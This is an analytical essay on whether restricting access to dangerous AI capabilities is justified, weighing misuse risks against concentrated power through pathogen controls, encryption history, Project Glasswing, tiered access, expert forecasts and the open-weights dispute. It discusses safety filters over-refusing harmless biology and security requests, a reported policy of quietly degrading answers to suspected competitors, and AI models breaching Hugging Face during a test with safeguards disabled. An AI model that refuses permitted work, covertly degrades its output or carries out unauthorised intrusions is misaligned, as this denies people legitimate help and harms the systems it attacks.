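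When the possible harm is enormous, even a small reduction in its likelihood can justify a small burden. Suppose an identity check takes each of 100 million users ten minutes a year. Together they lose about 1,900 years, roughly what 48 people lose if each dies 40 years early. If the check lowered the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people by one in 200,000, it would save 50 lives a year in expectation and make up for the lost time. But this calculation doesn't count the harm to people who lose access to the tool entirely because the check turns them away, such as a researcher in a country that the company doesn't serve.

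Some people reject this kind of calculation altogether, saying that a person who has done nothing wrong should not lose a liberty because somebody else might commit a crime. The objection is strong against measures that treat particular people as suspects, such as detention without trial, but weaker against limits on owning something extremely dangerous. Hardly anyone thinks that honest people have a right to keep smallpox at home. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who wanted the state to do very little, accepted that it may forbid some risky activities but thought it must then compensate the people this disadvantages. On that principle, a company that keeps its best security model from small firms might owe them free help with their defences.

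### Bostrom's remedies

If a technology made mass destruction easy, a register would not be enough. In his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom considers several limited measures and finds that none works against every such technology. General protection would require policing good enough to stop almost anyone before an attack, and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate.

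Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Encrypting messages doesn't hide them from the system, because the cameras record what people type. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

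Such a system would also produce false alarms. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder, and the software detects all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 each year. The police would investigate 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom expects that the public would probably support even jailing innocent people at that ratio if attackers had already destroyed a few great cities.

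Global governance matters here because one country without adequate controls could endanger all the others. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, a state that refused surveillance because its constitution protects privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists. Bostrom writes that one superpower could in theory prevent devastation by becoming dominant and imposing the controls on everyone else, though this would be the most complete form of concentrated control.

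Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, no rival country would be left to show a better way. Caplan shares this fear. Bostrom calls even a system that governments built but kept switched off "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use it, but he doesn't know how likely this is to work. He doesn't judge overall whether the protection surveillance offers would be worth the danger.

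His main argument against waiting is that such a system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days before the attacks. He adds that a system designed in calm times could be less oppressive than one governments rushed to build in a crisis. Both points are reasonable, but they justify preparing for total surveillance only if such a vulnerability is likely and milder measures would fail. He recommends starting with milder measures, such as monitoring laboratories and checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers.

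### American controls on dangerous pathogens

The United States has used measures like these for decades. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier. No law prevented him from owning them. The supplier wanted proof that he ran a laboratory, so he faxed a false letterhead with his home address. When he phoned to complain that the vials were late, his comments about his plans made the staff suspicious. Police found the vials unopened in his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

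Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, describes how the rules developed. Stephen Morse, of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, co-chaired the committee that designed the first version, so he isn't a neutral judge of the rules. An April 1996 law led to rules that made laboratories register if they sent or received a listed pathogen or toxin. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the controls to anyone who possessed one. It barred several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and most citizens of states the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. Everyone else needed a security check. By the end of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities.

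*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) provides the best measurement of how much the rules hindered research. It compares the number of research papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus with research funding, and does the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
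|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

In The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said that research had become perhaps 5 times as expensive for anthrax and twice as expensive for Ebola. But papers on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. Dividing by that increase leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research scientists were doing or the rising cost of animal experiments. Biodefence funding also rose sharply after 2001, and a sudden increase in funding may produce fewer papers per dollar under any rules.

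The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose, and the research spread to more institutions. This counts against the assumption that restricting a technology always concentrates it, though the government was also paying more people to do the work. International collaboration on anthrax declined. Scientists complained about paperwork and delays, but in a later survey 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

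The benefit is much harder to measure. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none of theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that the sample had been destroyed at a shipping facility. That is a good record, but there is no comparable count from before the rules, so nobody can say how many thefts they prevented. Someone with microbiological training can also isolate many of the listed organisms from nature. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* identifies another gap in the controls, which cover only whole genomes and not shorter dangerous sequences.

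The original rules would not have stopped Bruce Ivins either, because he was an authorised researcher. The government later required laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to keep assessing their staff. All these checks apply to thousands of specialists, who in return may work with material that nobody else can have. An equivalent rule for AI models could apply to hundreds of millions of people.

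### Encryption and explosives

Encryption software is a closer parallel to a downloaded model, because anyone can copy it almost for free. For much of the 1990s, US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies generally had to sell weaker versions abroad. Officials wanted to be able to read the messages of foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. But Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and a 1999 survey at George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000. When Schneier and two colleagues counted again in 2016, about two thirds of the 865 products they found were foreign.

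The controls therefore couldn't keep strong encryption from an attacker who went looking for it. They may have worked for a time against careless attackers, who used whatever came with their computers. The harm to honest users lasted much longer. Many websites still supported the weakened "export-grade" encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force browsers to use it and then read the traffic.

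Many ingredients of explosives have ordinary uses. In September 2014 the European Union began to restrict public sales of several chemicals that bomb-makers use. Terrorists still set off home-made explosives in Brussels in 2016, killing 32 people, and in Manchester in 2017, killing 22. The EU later tightened the rules. Some plotters may have given up or attracted attention by trying to buy the chemicals, but nobody can tell how many bombings, if any, the rules prevented.

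Attackers can also exploit exemptions for legitimate trades. Before his attacks in Norway in 2011, Anders Breivik registered a farm business so that he could order fertiliser for a bomb without arousing suspicion. Others switch weapons. In 2016 a man in Nice killed 86 people with a lorry, more than died in the Brussels and Manchester bombings combined. Such switching weakens the case for controls on ordinary explosives, but there is no common substitute for a contagious pathogen.

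### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public when it announced the model in April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that during testing the model found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

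Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*). In June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more, among them suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Everyone else had to do without, including most independent researchers and small software firms. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need tools this capable, so the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

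By Anthropic's figures, those with access to the model benefited greatly. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found using Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. They found that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

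Repairs came more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and others who maintain open-source software, and they had patched 75. Many reports were recent, and some fixes may have gone uncounted, but several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The head start therefore helps only to the extent that users install patches before then.

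Nobody knows how many attacks a public release would have caused. Still, the case for this restriction is fairly good by the usual tests. It took away nothing that users already had, it was temporary by design, and people who never touched the model benefited from safer software. The main objection is that one company chose who got an early defence, and many of the first places went to some of the world's largest firms. There was good reason to include those firms, because their products run on billions of devices, but small competitors still had to wait.

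### Vetted hackers and refused biology questions

OpenAI also uses tiered access for its models that are best at hacking. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the company offers them through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. Neither company appears to have published how many honest applicants it turns away or how many attacks its programme has prevented.

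The Trump administration at first asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its cyber safeguards, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Tiered access makes it easier for officials to apply such pressure. That can be useful when the danger is real, but an official with a grudge could also try to influence who gets access.

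Limits on biology questions affect far more people. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander jokes that one can tell how worried Anthropic is about bioterrorism by how fast Claude Fable seizes up at a biology question. He adds that it has since become slightly more graceful. Safety filters can block ordinary questions from students, nurses and biologists. No published figure shows how often this happens, but some false alarms are unavoidable. For example, a filter might check a million biology questions a day, ten of them from would-be attackers. If it blocks nine of those ten and 1 per cent of the rest, it stops about 10,000 harmless questions a day.

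Each refusal of a harmless request does little damage, and the filters have some effect, since they kept the bird flu researcher described in Anthropic's records on weaker models. But a user refused by one company can ask a more permissive model. If an open-weight model will give the same answer, the filter still annoys the student without stopping the attacker.

### The defenders of Hugging Face

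The clearest harm to a law-abiding user came in July 2026, when an AI system broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later revealed that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), OpenAI had turned off the models' safeguards for the test.

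Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion. Its staff then needed to work out what the attacker had done in more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading closed models through the ordinary commercial services. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the passwords and other credentials in the records never left its systems.

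Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further, arguing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Nvidia cited the breach when it launched an alliance to promote open security tools.

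Hugging Face had detected the attack by other means, and the refusals affected its reconstruction of what had happened. Help Net Security therefore overstates the case when it writes that effective defence would have been impossible without the switch. Nobody seems to have estimated how much time or data the company lost because of the refusals. Its business also depends on open models, which gives its chief executive, Clem Delangue, a reason to stress their value.

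Even so, the safeguards failed the test of effectiveness here, because they blocked the victim's requests without stopping the attacker. Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals by arranging vetted access beforehand, but the credentials would still have left the company. Using an open model avoided the refusals and kept the credentials in-house. The breach also shows that restricting open models would not stop every attack, because this one came from closed models at a leading company. According to Help Net Security, Amodei replied to supporters of open models that open access doesn't always help defenders more than attackers, and that rigorous testing before release should determine whether a particular model is too risky.

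### "Only outlaws will have AI"

Supporters of open weights have adapted an old slogan about guns. As Alexander quotes it, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". They argue that criminals would ignore a ban that honest people obeyed, so it would disarm defenders without affecting attackers.

The slogan is close to the truth for a model that is already public. If the United States banned the use of GLM-5.2 tomorrow, Hugging Face would delete its copy, but a ransomware gang would keep one. The history of encryption also supports the argument. But the slogan assumes that outlaws can get whatever the law forbids, and the pathogen rules suggest that sometimes they can't. Harris used a fax machine to obtain plague bacteria when no law prevented it, while laboratories reported no thefts in seven years under the later controls.

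An unreleased model is more like a pathogen in a locked freezer. An outlaw would have to steal it, train an equivalent or find a corrupt insider. A hostile state or a rich gang might manage this. A disturbed loner, the attacker Amodei fears most in biology, probably could not until someone released a similar model. The slogan also depends on honest people with AI being able to stop outlaws with AI, which is more plausible for hacking than for a plague.

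### Konwinski's research commons

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he doesn't want openness at all costs. But he objects that a few private companies now decide who may work with the most capable systems and which research is allowed.

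Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski is less concerned about the bad decision than about the company's belief that it was entitled to make it. He compares AI to electricity and the early internet, where engineers chose open standards that anyone could build on without permission. He also argues that safety depends on error correction, and that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could examine mistakes openly. He concludes that a technology that might threaten the whole species needs more independent researchers.

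The complaint about the policy is justified, because a user who doesn't know about a restriction can't contest it or go elsewhere. The comparison with aviation is less convincing, because engineers can learn from a crash that the rest of the world survives, but a society may not recover from the release of a contagious pathogen.

Konwinski wants a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, that would give scientists from many institutions the computing power and models they need without requiring them to join a private laboratory. He doesn't propose giving everyone the most dangerous models. If the commons checked its members, it could avoid most of the danger of open release, because far fewer people would have access. An approved scientist could still be the attacker, as the Ivins case shows. Somebody would also still have to decide who belongs, but it would no longer be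 companies that compete with the applicants.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander thinks open-weight models will probably not stay legal in the long run, yet he advises people who worry about AI not to campaign against them. He argues that the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster but reacts strongly, even excessively, once one has begun. He concludes that people should spend political effort on early action only when waiting for a first small disaster would be too late. He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, but not misuse by criminals.

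If criminals use open models for hacking, he expects billions of dollars in damage and then a ban, long before the internet collapses. He applies the same reasoning to biology. Most bioterrorists are very bad at it, and the median death toll in the incidents he looked at is zero. He expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. When an attack that would have killed one person kills two, he predicts that the government will panic and ban everything. Until then, he argues, society can enjoy the benefits of open models and find out whether defenders can keep up.

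Alexander also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no attempted attack to serve as a warning between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. As a rough calculation, if there is one attempt every five years on average, and AI takes two years to get from one level to the other, there is a 67 per cent chance of no attempt in between. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm people. If attempts became three times as frequent, there would still be a 30 per cent chance of no warning.

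The history of the pathogen rules partly supports Alexander. Harris's order hurt nobody, but it led to a narrow law within a year, and the anthrax letters led to a much stricter one. The Hugging Face breach supports him less, because a small disaster makes people act but doesn't guarantee that they will agree on what caused it. He cites the breach as an example of how people react after the event, but many in the industry concluded from it that defenders needed more open models and fewer safeguards.

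A late ban would also leave every earlier model in circulation. This is tolerable if danger rises gradually, because those models would be only slightly harmful, but not if one release is suddenly much more dangerous. Waiting is therefore a reasonable policy for hacking, where early attacks are frequent and victims can usually recover, but for contagious pathogens it relies too heavily on a warning that may never come.

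### Bans, checks, tiers and materials

Governments and companies have four main ways to keep dangerous abilities from a few people, and the burden falls on different groups.

| Measure | Burden on law-abiding people | Likely effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing a model | Nobody outside the company can run or adapt it | Delays attackers who can't steal or train one | Foreign developers may publish a similar model |
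| Identity checks | Small for most, but some people lose access entirely | Deter some attackers and help to trace others | Attackers use false or stolen identities |
| Tiered access | Falls on people who fail or can't get vetting | Gives defenders a head start | The gatekeeper may be biased or admit the wrong person |
| Controls on physical materials | Falls mainly on laboratories, suppliers and certain trades | Can stop an attack whichever model the attacker used | No use against cyberattacks or where materials are common |

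For biology, controls on materials best meet the test of least restrictive means. They affect thousands of specialists rather than every computer user, and they keep working after a model leaks. American experience suggests they can make research considerably more expensive, so regulators should reserve the strictest rules for the most dangerous materials, as the United States began to do in 2010. Suppliers also need to question their customers, because alert staff stopped Harris when an official form would not have.

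Cyberattacks need no special materials, so the choice is mostly between tiered access and open release. Tiered access makes sense for a new model that finds software flaws faster than people can fix them. It becomes harder to justify once attackers have an equivalent model, because it then limits only the defenders.

Identity checks can make other restrictions narrower. After the American order of June 2026, Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic might have cut off only foreign nationals instead of every customer. But the company would also hold a record of who its users are and everything they ask, and a government could demand that record.

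A ban on publication places the widest burden and depends most on other countries' cooperation, so it needs the strongest justification. It is hard to defend when an equivalent model is already free to download. The case for a ban is strongest for an unreleased model that would help amateurs make a contagious pathogen from materials too common to control.

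## Surveys, forecasts and stated positions

Laboratory trials and historical records can't show how likely an engineered plague or a permanent tyranny is, so researchers have asked experts to estimate these dangers. A few surveys put misuse by many people and abuse by a small group on the same scale, which other kinds of evidence rarely do. In the summer of 2026, companies and officials also said publicly which danger they feared more.

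### Surveys that cover both dangers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of AI Impacts' recurring survey of people who publish at leading AI venues. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,345 were asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Seventy-three per cent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

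AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that between 69 and 72 per cent of the researchers surveyed had that level of concern about dangerous groups, authoritarian control and growing inequality. The figures for the first two are still within three points of each other. But the researchers answered in December 2024, before Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 hacking campaign and before the American government forced the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

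Equal shares of researchers worry about the two dangers, but they may expect far more harm from one than the other. Someone who expects 20,000 deaths a year from one danger and 2 million from the other could call both an extreme concern. Grace and colleagues add that a respondent might worry about a scenario because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which. Still, many researchers don't see the two fears as alternatives, because if 73 per cent worry about each, at least 46 per cent must worry about both.

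*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to measuring expected harm. In late 2025, its 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. They did so in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts made one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and another assuming "pragmatic" measures.

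| Question | Weapons, cyberattacks or dangerous groups | Power centralization or authoritarian control |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023: substantial or extreme concern | 73% | 73% |
| Delphi study: chance of catastrophe, no new measures | 21% | 18% |
| Delphi study: chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures | 12% | 11% |
| Delphi study: share of experts naming it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

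Misuse comes out slightly ahead in the Delphi study, but the differences are too small to support a ranking. The uncertainty ranges for 21 and 18 per cent mostly overlap (about 15 to 28 and 12 to 25). If all 272 experts named their top concerns, the gap in the last row amounts to nine people.

The definition of catastrophe matters more than these gaps. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count the same as a permanent world dictatorship. The study acknowledges that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, power centralization could cause far more expected harm than misuse, despite its slightly lower probability. However, some experts may have been thinking mainly of unequal wealth, which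 the study includes in its definition of power centralization.

Experts expected the pragmatic measures in the table to lower both risks. This is of limited help in judging the charge that safety rules concentrate power, because the answers don't show what experts think restricting access would do. The question described the measures only as practical, cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI. An expert could have imagined audits and whistle-blower protection, which limit the powerful, or a ban on open weights, which might do the opposite.

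### How wording and selection change the answers

Small changes in a question can produce very different answers. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Wording matters even more for rare disasters. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. Surveys can't measure opinion finely enough to detect a change of 0.06 percentage points in the yearly chance of tyranny, which was enough to reverse the verdict on restriction in the earlier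 worked example.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public Harvard event on AI and human extinction. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was about 50 per cent. AI researchers had given a median of 5 per cent to a very similar question in 2023. Some of that gap comes from the wording and the date, but people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most to begin with.

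Selection could bias the comparison in either direction. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that they most often raised concentration of power and fast progress out of public view. The interviews were about automating AI research, a subject that naturally brings secretive companies to mind. In the latest AI Impacts round, only 10 per cent of the researchers invited replied. Portfolio reports that employees of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. These employees know the newest models best, but they would also hold much of the power that critics worry about.

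### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

A forecast of a specific event within a set period avoids some of these problems because people can later check it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is the most relevant study of misuse. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

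The median expert put this at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts also considered a more direct assumption, that AI let half of non-experts make a living influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was then 1.25 per cent a year, but it fell to 0.4 per cent with safeguards, close to the original estimate. Together, the safeguards would require developers to keep the weights of frontier models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, and would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

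This is the best support in any forecast for premise 4, that restriction can keep capabilities from attackers. But only part of the package restricts access to AI, and the forecast doesn't separate the effect of those restrictions from the effect of DNA screening, which many opponents of restriction would accept. If screening accounted for most of the package's effect, the case for closed weights would be much weaker.

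An estimate of deaths makes it possible to apply the decision rule. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates both to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and to plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent. It equates this rise of 0.85 percentage points with 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's study lower the risk by the same 0.85 points, so at 1.4 million deaths per epidemic they would save about 12,000 lives a year.

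Assuming a tyranny would kill 50 million people, the package would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of tyranny by more than about 0.024 percentage points. If DNA screening accounted for three quarters of the benefit, closed weights and jailbreak protection would save 3,000 lives, and their threshold would be 0.006 points. Increases this small would be hard to rule out.

### How well the biological forecasts have held up

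Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI wouldn't match top virologists on written tests until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Forecasters overestimated how well beginners with AI would do at laboratory work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they came out. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of beginners with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 per cent, while superforecasters had a median of 16 per cent. The subgroups were small, so this doesn't prove that general forecasters are better, but it is a reason not to assume that expertise in viruses makes someone good at predicting what amateurs can do with them.

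The two studies' forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The experts in the first thought the yearly risk would rise to 1.5 per cent if an AI model matched the virologists. A model had done so by the time of the second, yet the new group's median for a large human-caused outbreak was only 0.3 per cent. Their definition was also slightly broader, since it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The second study surveyed different people, some of whom may not have known about o3's result. Even so, the 1.5 per cent figure is poor evidence of the risk today.

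After seeing the trial results, the second group lowered its median to 0.2 per cent. It also thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the risk of an outbreak would only about double. This makes sense if laboratory skill is one obstacle among several.

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the group put the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. "Human-caused" also included laboratory accidents, so even a perfect forecast would overstate the risk from terrorists.

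### Forecasts of authoritarian rule

None of these biological forecasts has an exact counterpart for a seizure of power with AI, but the same institute, the Forecasting Research Institute, asked a related question in a survey in May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies, all except China and Russia. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of those eight will have become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median forecast was that the number of authoritarian states in the top ten would stay about the same.

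Comparing the 25 per cent forecast with the epidemic medians is unsound, although it is higher than any of them, at about 2 per cent a year if spread evenly over the years to 2040. A country can become authoritarian, by the democracy index that the forecasters used, without killing anyone or using AI, and voters may later reverse the change. The experts also didn't estimate whether limiting access to AI would make such a change more or less likely. The forecast supports the critics' claim that powerful AI could strengthen repression, but it doesn't show how much a restriction adds to the danger, which is the figure the decision rule needs.

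The same survey gives a reason to doubt the high probabilities in the Delphi study. Its median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert thought such an event, if it happened, was equally likely to come before or after 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31 per cent by 2035. The Delphi experts saw a 21 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone, although they defined a catastrophe as killing more than a million people, costing more than $100 billion or doing comparable harm to society. The gap may be partly because the Delphi study reports averages, which a few very worried people can pull up, while the institute reports medians.

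The institute also asked when the American, British or European authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June, and two days later the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order didn't count because both models were already out, so the forecast could prove right and still miss the kind of government control that people are worried about.

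### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute over open weights became a public contest in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open-weight models, including by imposing sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of copying American models by distillation. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

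Technology companies answered with an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They warned that if everyone depended on a handful of closed models, one failure could affect many users, and the companies in control would face less competition. They said open models would let many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also defended distillation as a normal technique that policymakers shouldn't confuse with theft.

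The point about competition is the strongest. The point about breaches is weaker, because stealing a closed model gives the thief roughly what releasing an open one gives everybody. Outside researchers can find flaws in an open model, but fixes don't reach copies already downloaded.

Anthropic did not sign, and published a reply by Amodei on 27 July. His main concern is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether they publish their models, and that the worst model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. His secondary concerns are misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and models that don't behave as intended. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of these risks than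 closed ones.

Amodei rejects a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He says that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to them because it too would suffer from AI-assisted biological weapons.

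He disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, and wants tests to settle such questions before release. Testing is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it can't show how fast a government would distribute vaccines.

Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of safety rules, considers a form of concentrated control the greatest danger, ahead of misuse by many people. He most fears control by foreign dictatorships, and his remedy would keep the most powerful AI under American control. Critics such as Howard are at least as worried about the American companies and officials who would then control it.

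His rejection of a ban on open weights is also limited, because elsewhere he supports giving the government power to block the release of unsafe models. Testers would have to assume that users will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so it could fail a test that an equally capable closed model would pass. The government could then block that open-weight model without banning open weights in general.

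### Sacks and the power of regulators

The argument resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker claimed on a podcast that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Baker's evidence was hearsay and shows little except how far trust had broken down.

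Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei replied on 15 August, rejecting the choice between regulation that concentrates power and open models that spread it. He pointed out that institutions such as courts can decentralise power. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the cost of computing, and said open-weight models merely shift power to whoever has the most chips. He said the right rules could reduce the dangers of AI and constrain the leading companies while leaving room for open models. He supported a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under a federal agency's supervision.

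David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", saying that Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. He called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China, which he said wouldn't accept the same constraints. Sacks described the dispute as one between Amodei, who thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, and opponents who think it is "too powerful to centralize".

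Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic favours exempting companies with low revenue or small training budgets, so that the burden falls on the leaders. This protects start-ups, but a challenger would lose its exemption just as it came close to competing with Anthropic. A body like FINRA would also be at risk of capture, because the firms it regulates fund it and help govern it. Amodei's plan would need to give outsiders real authority over the tests.

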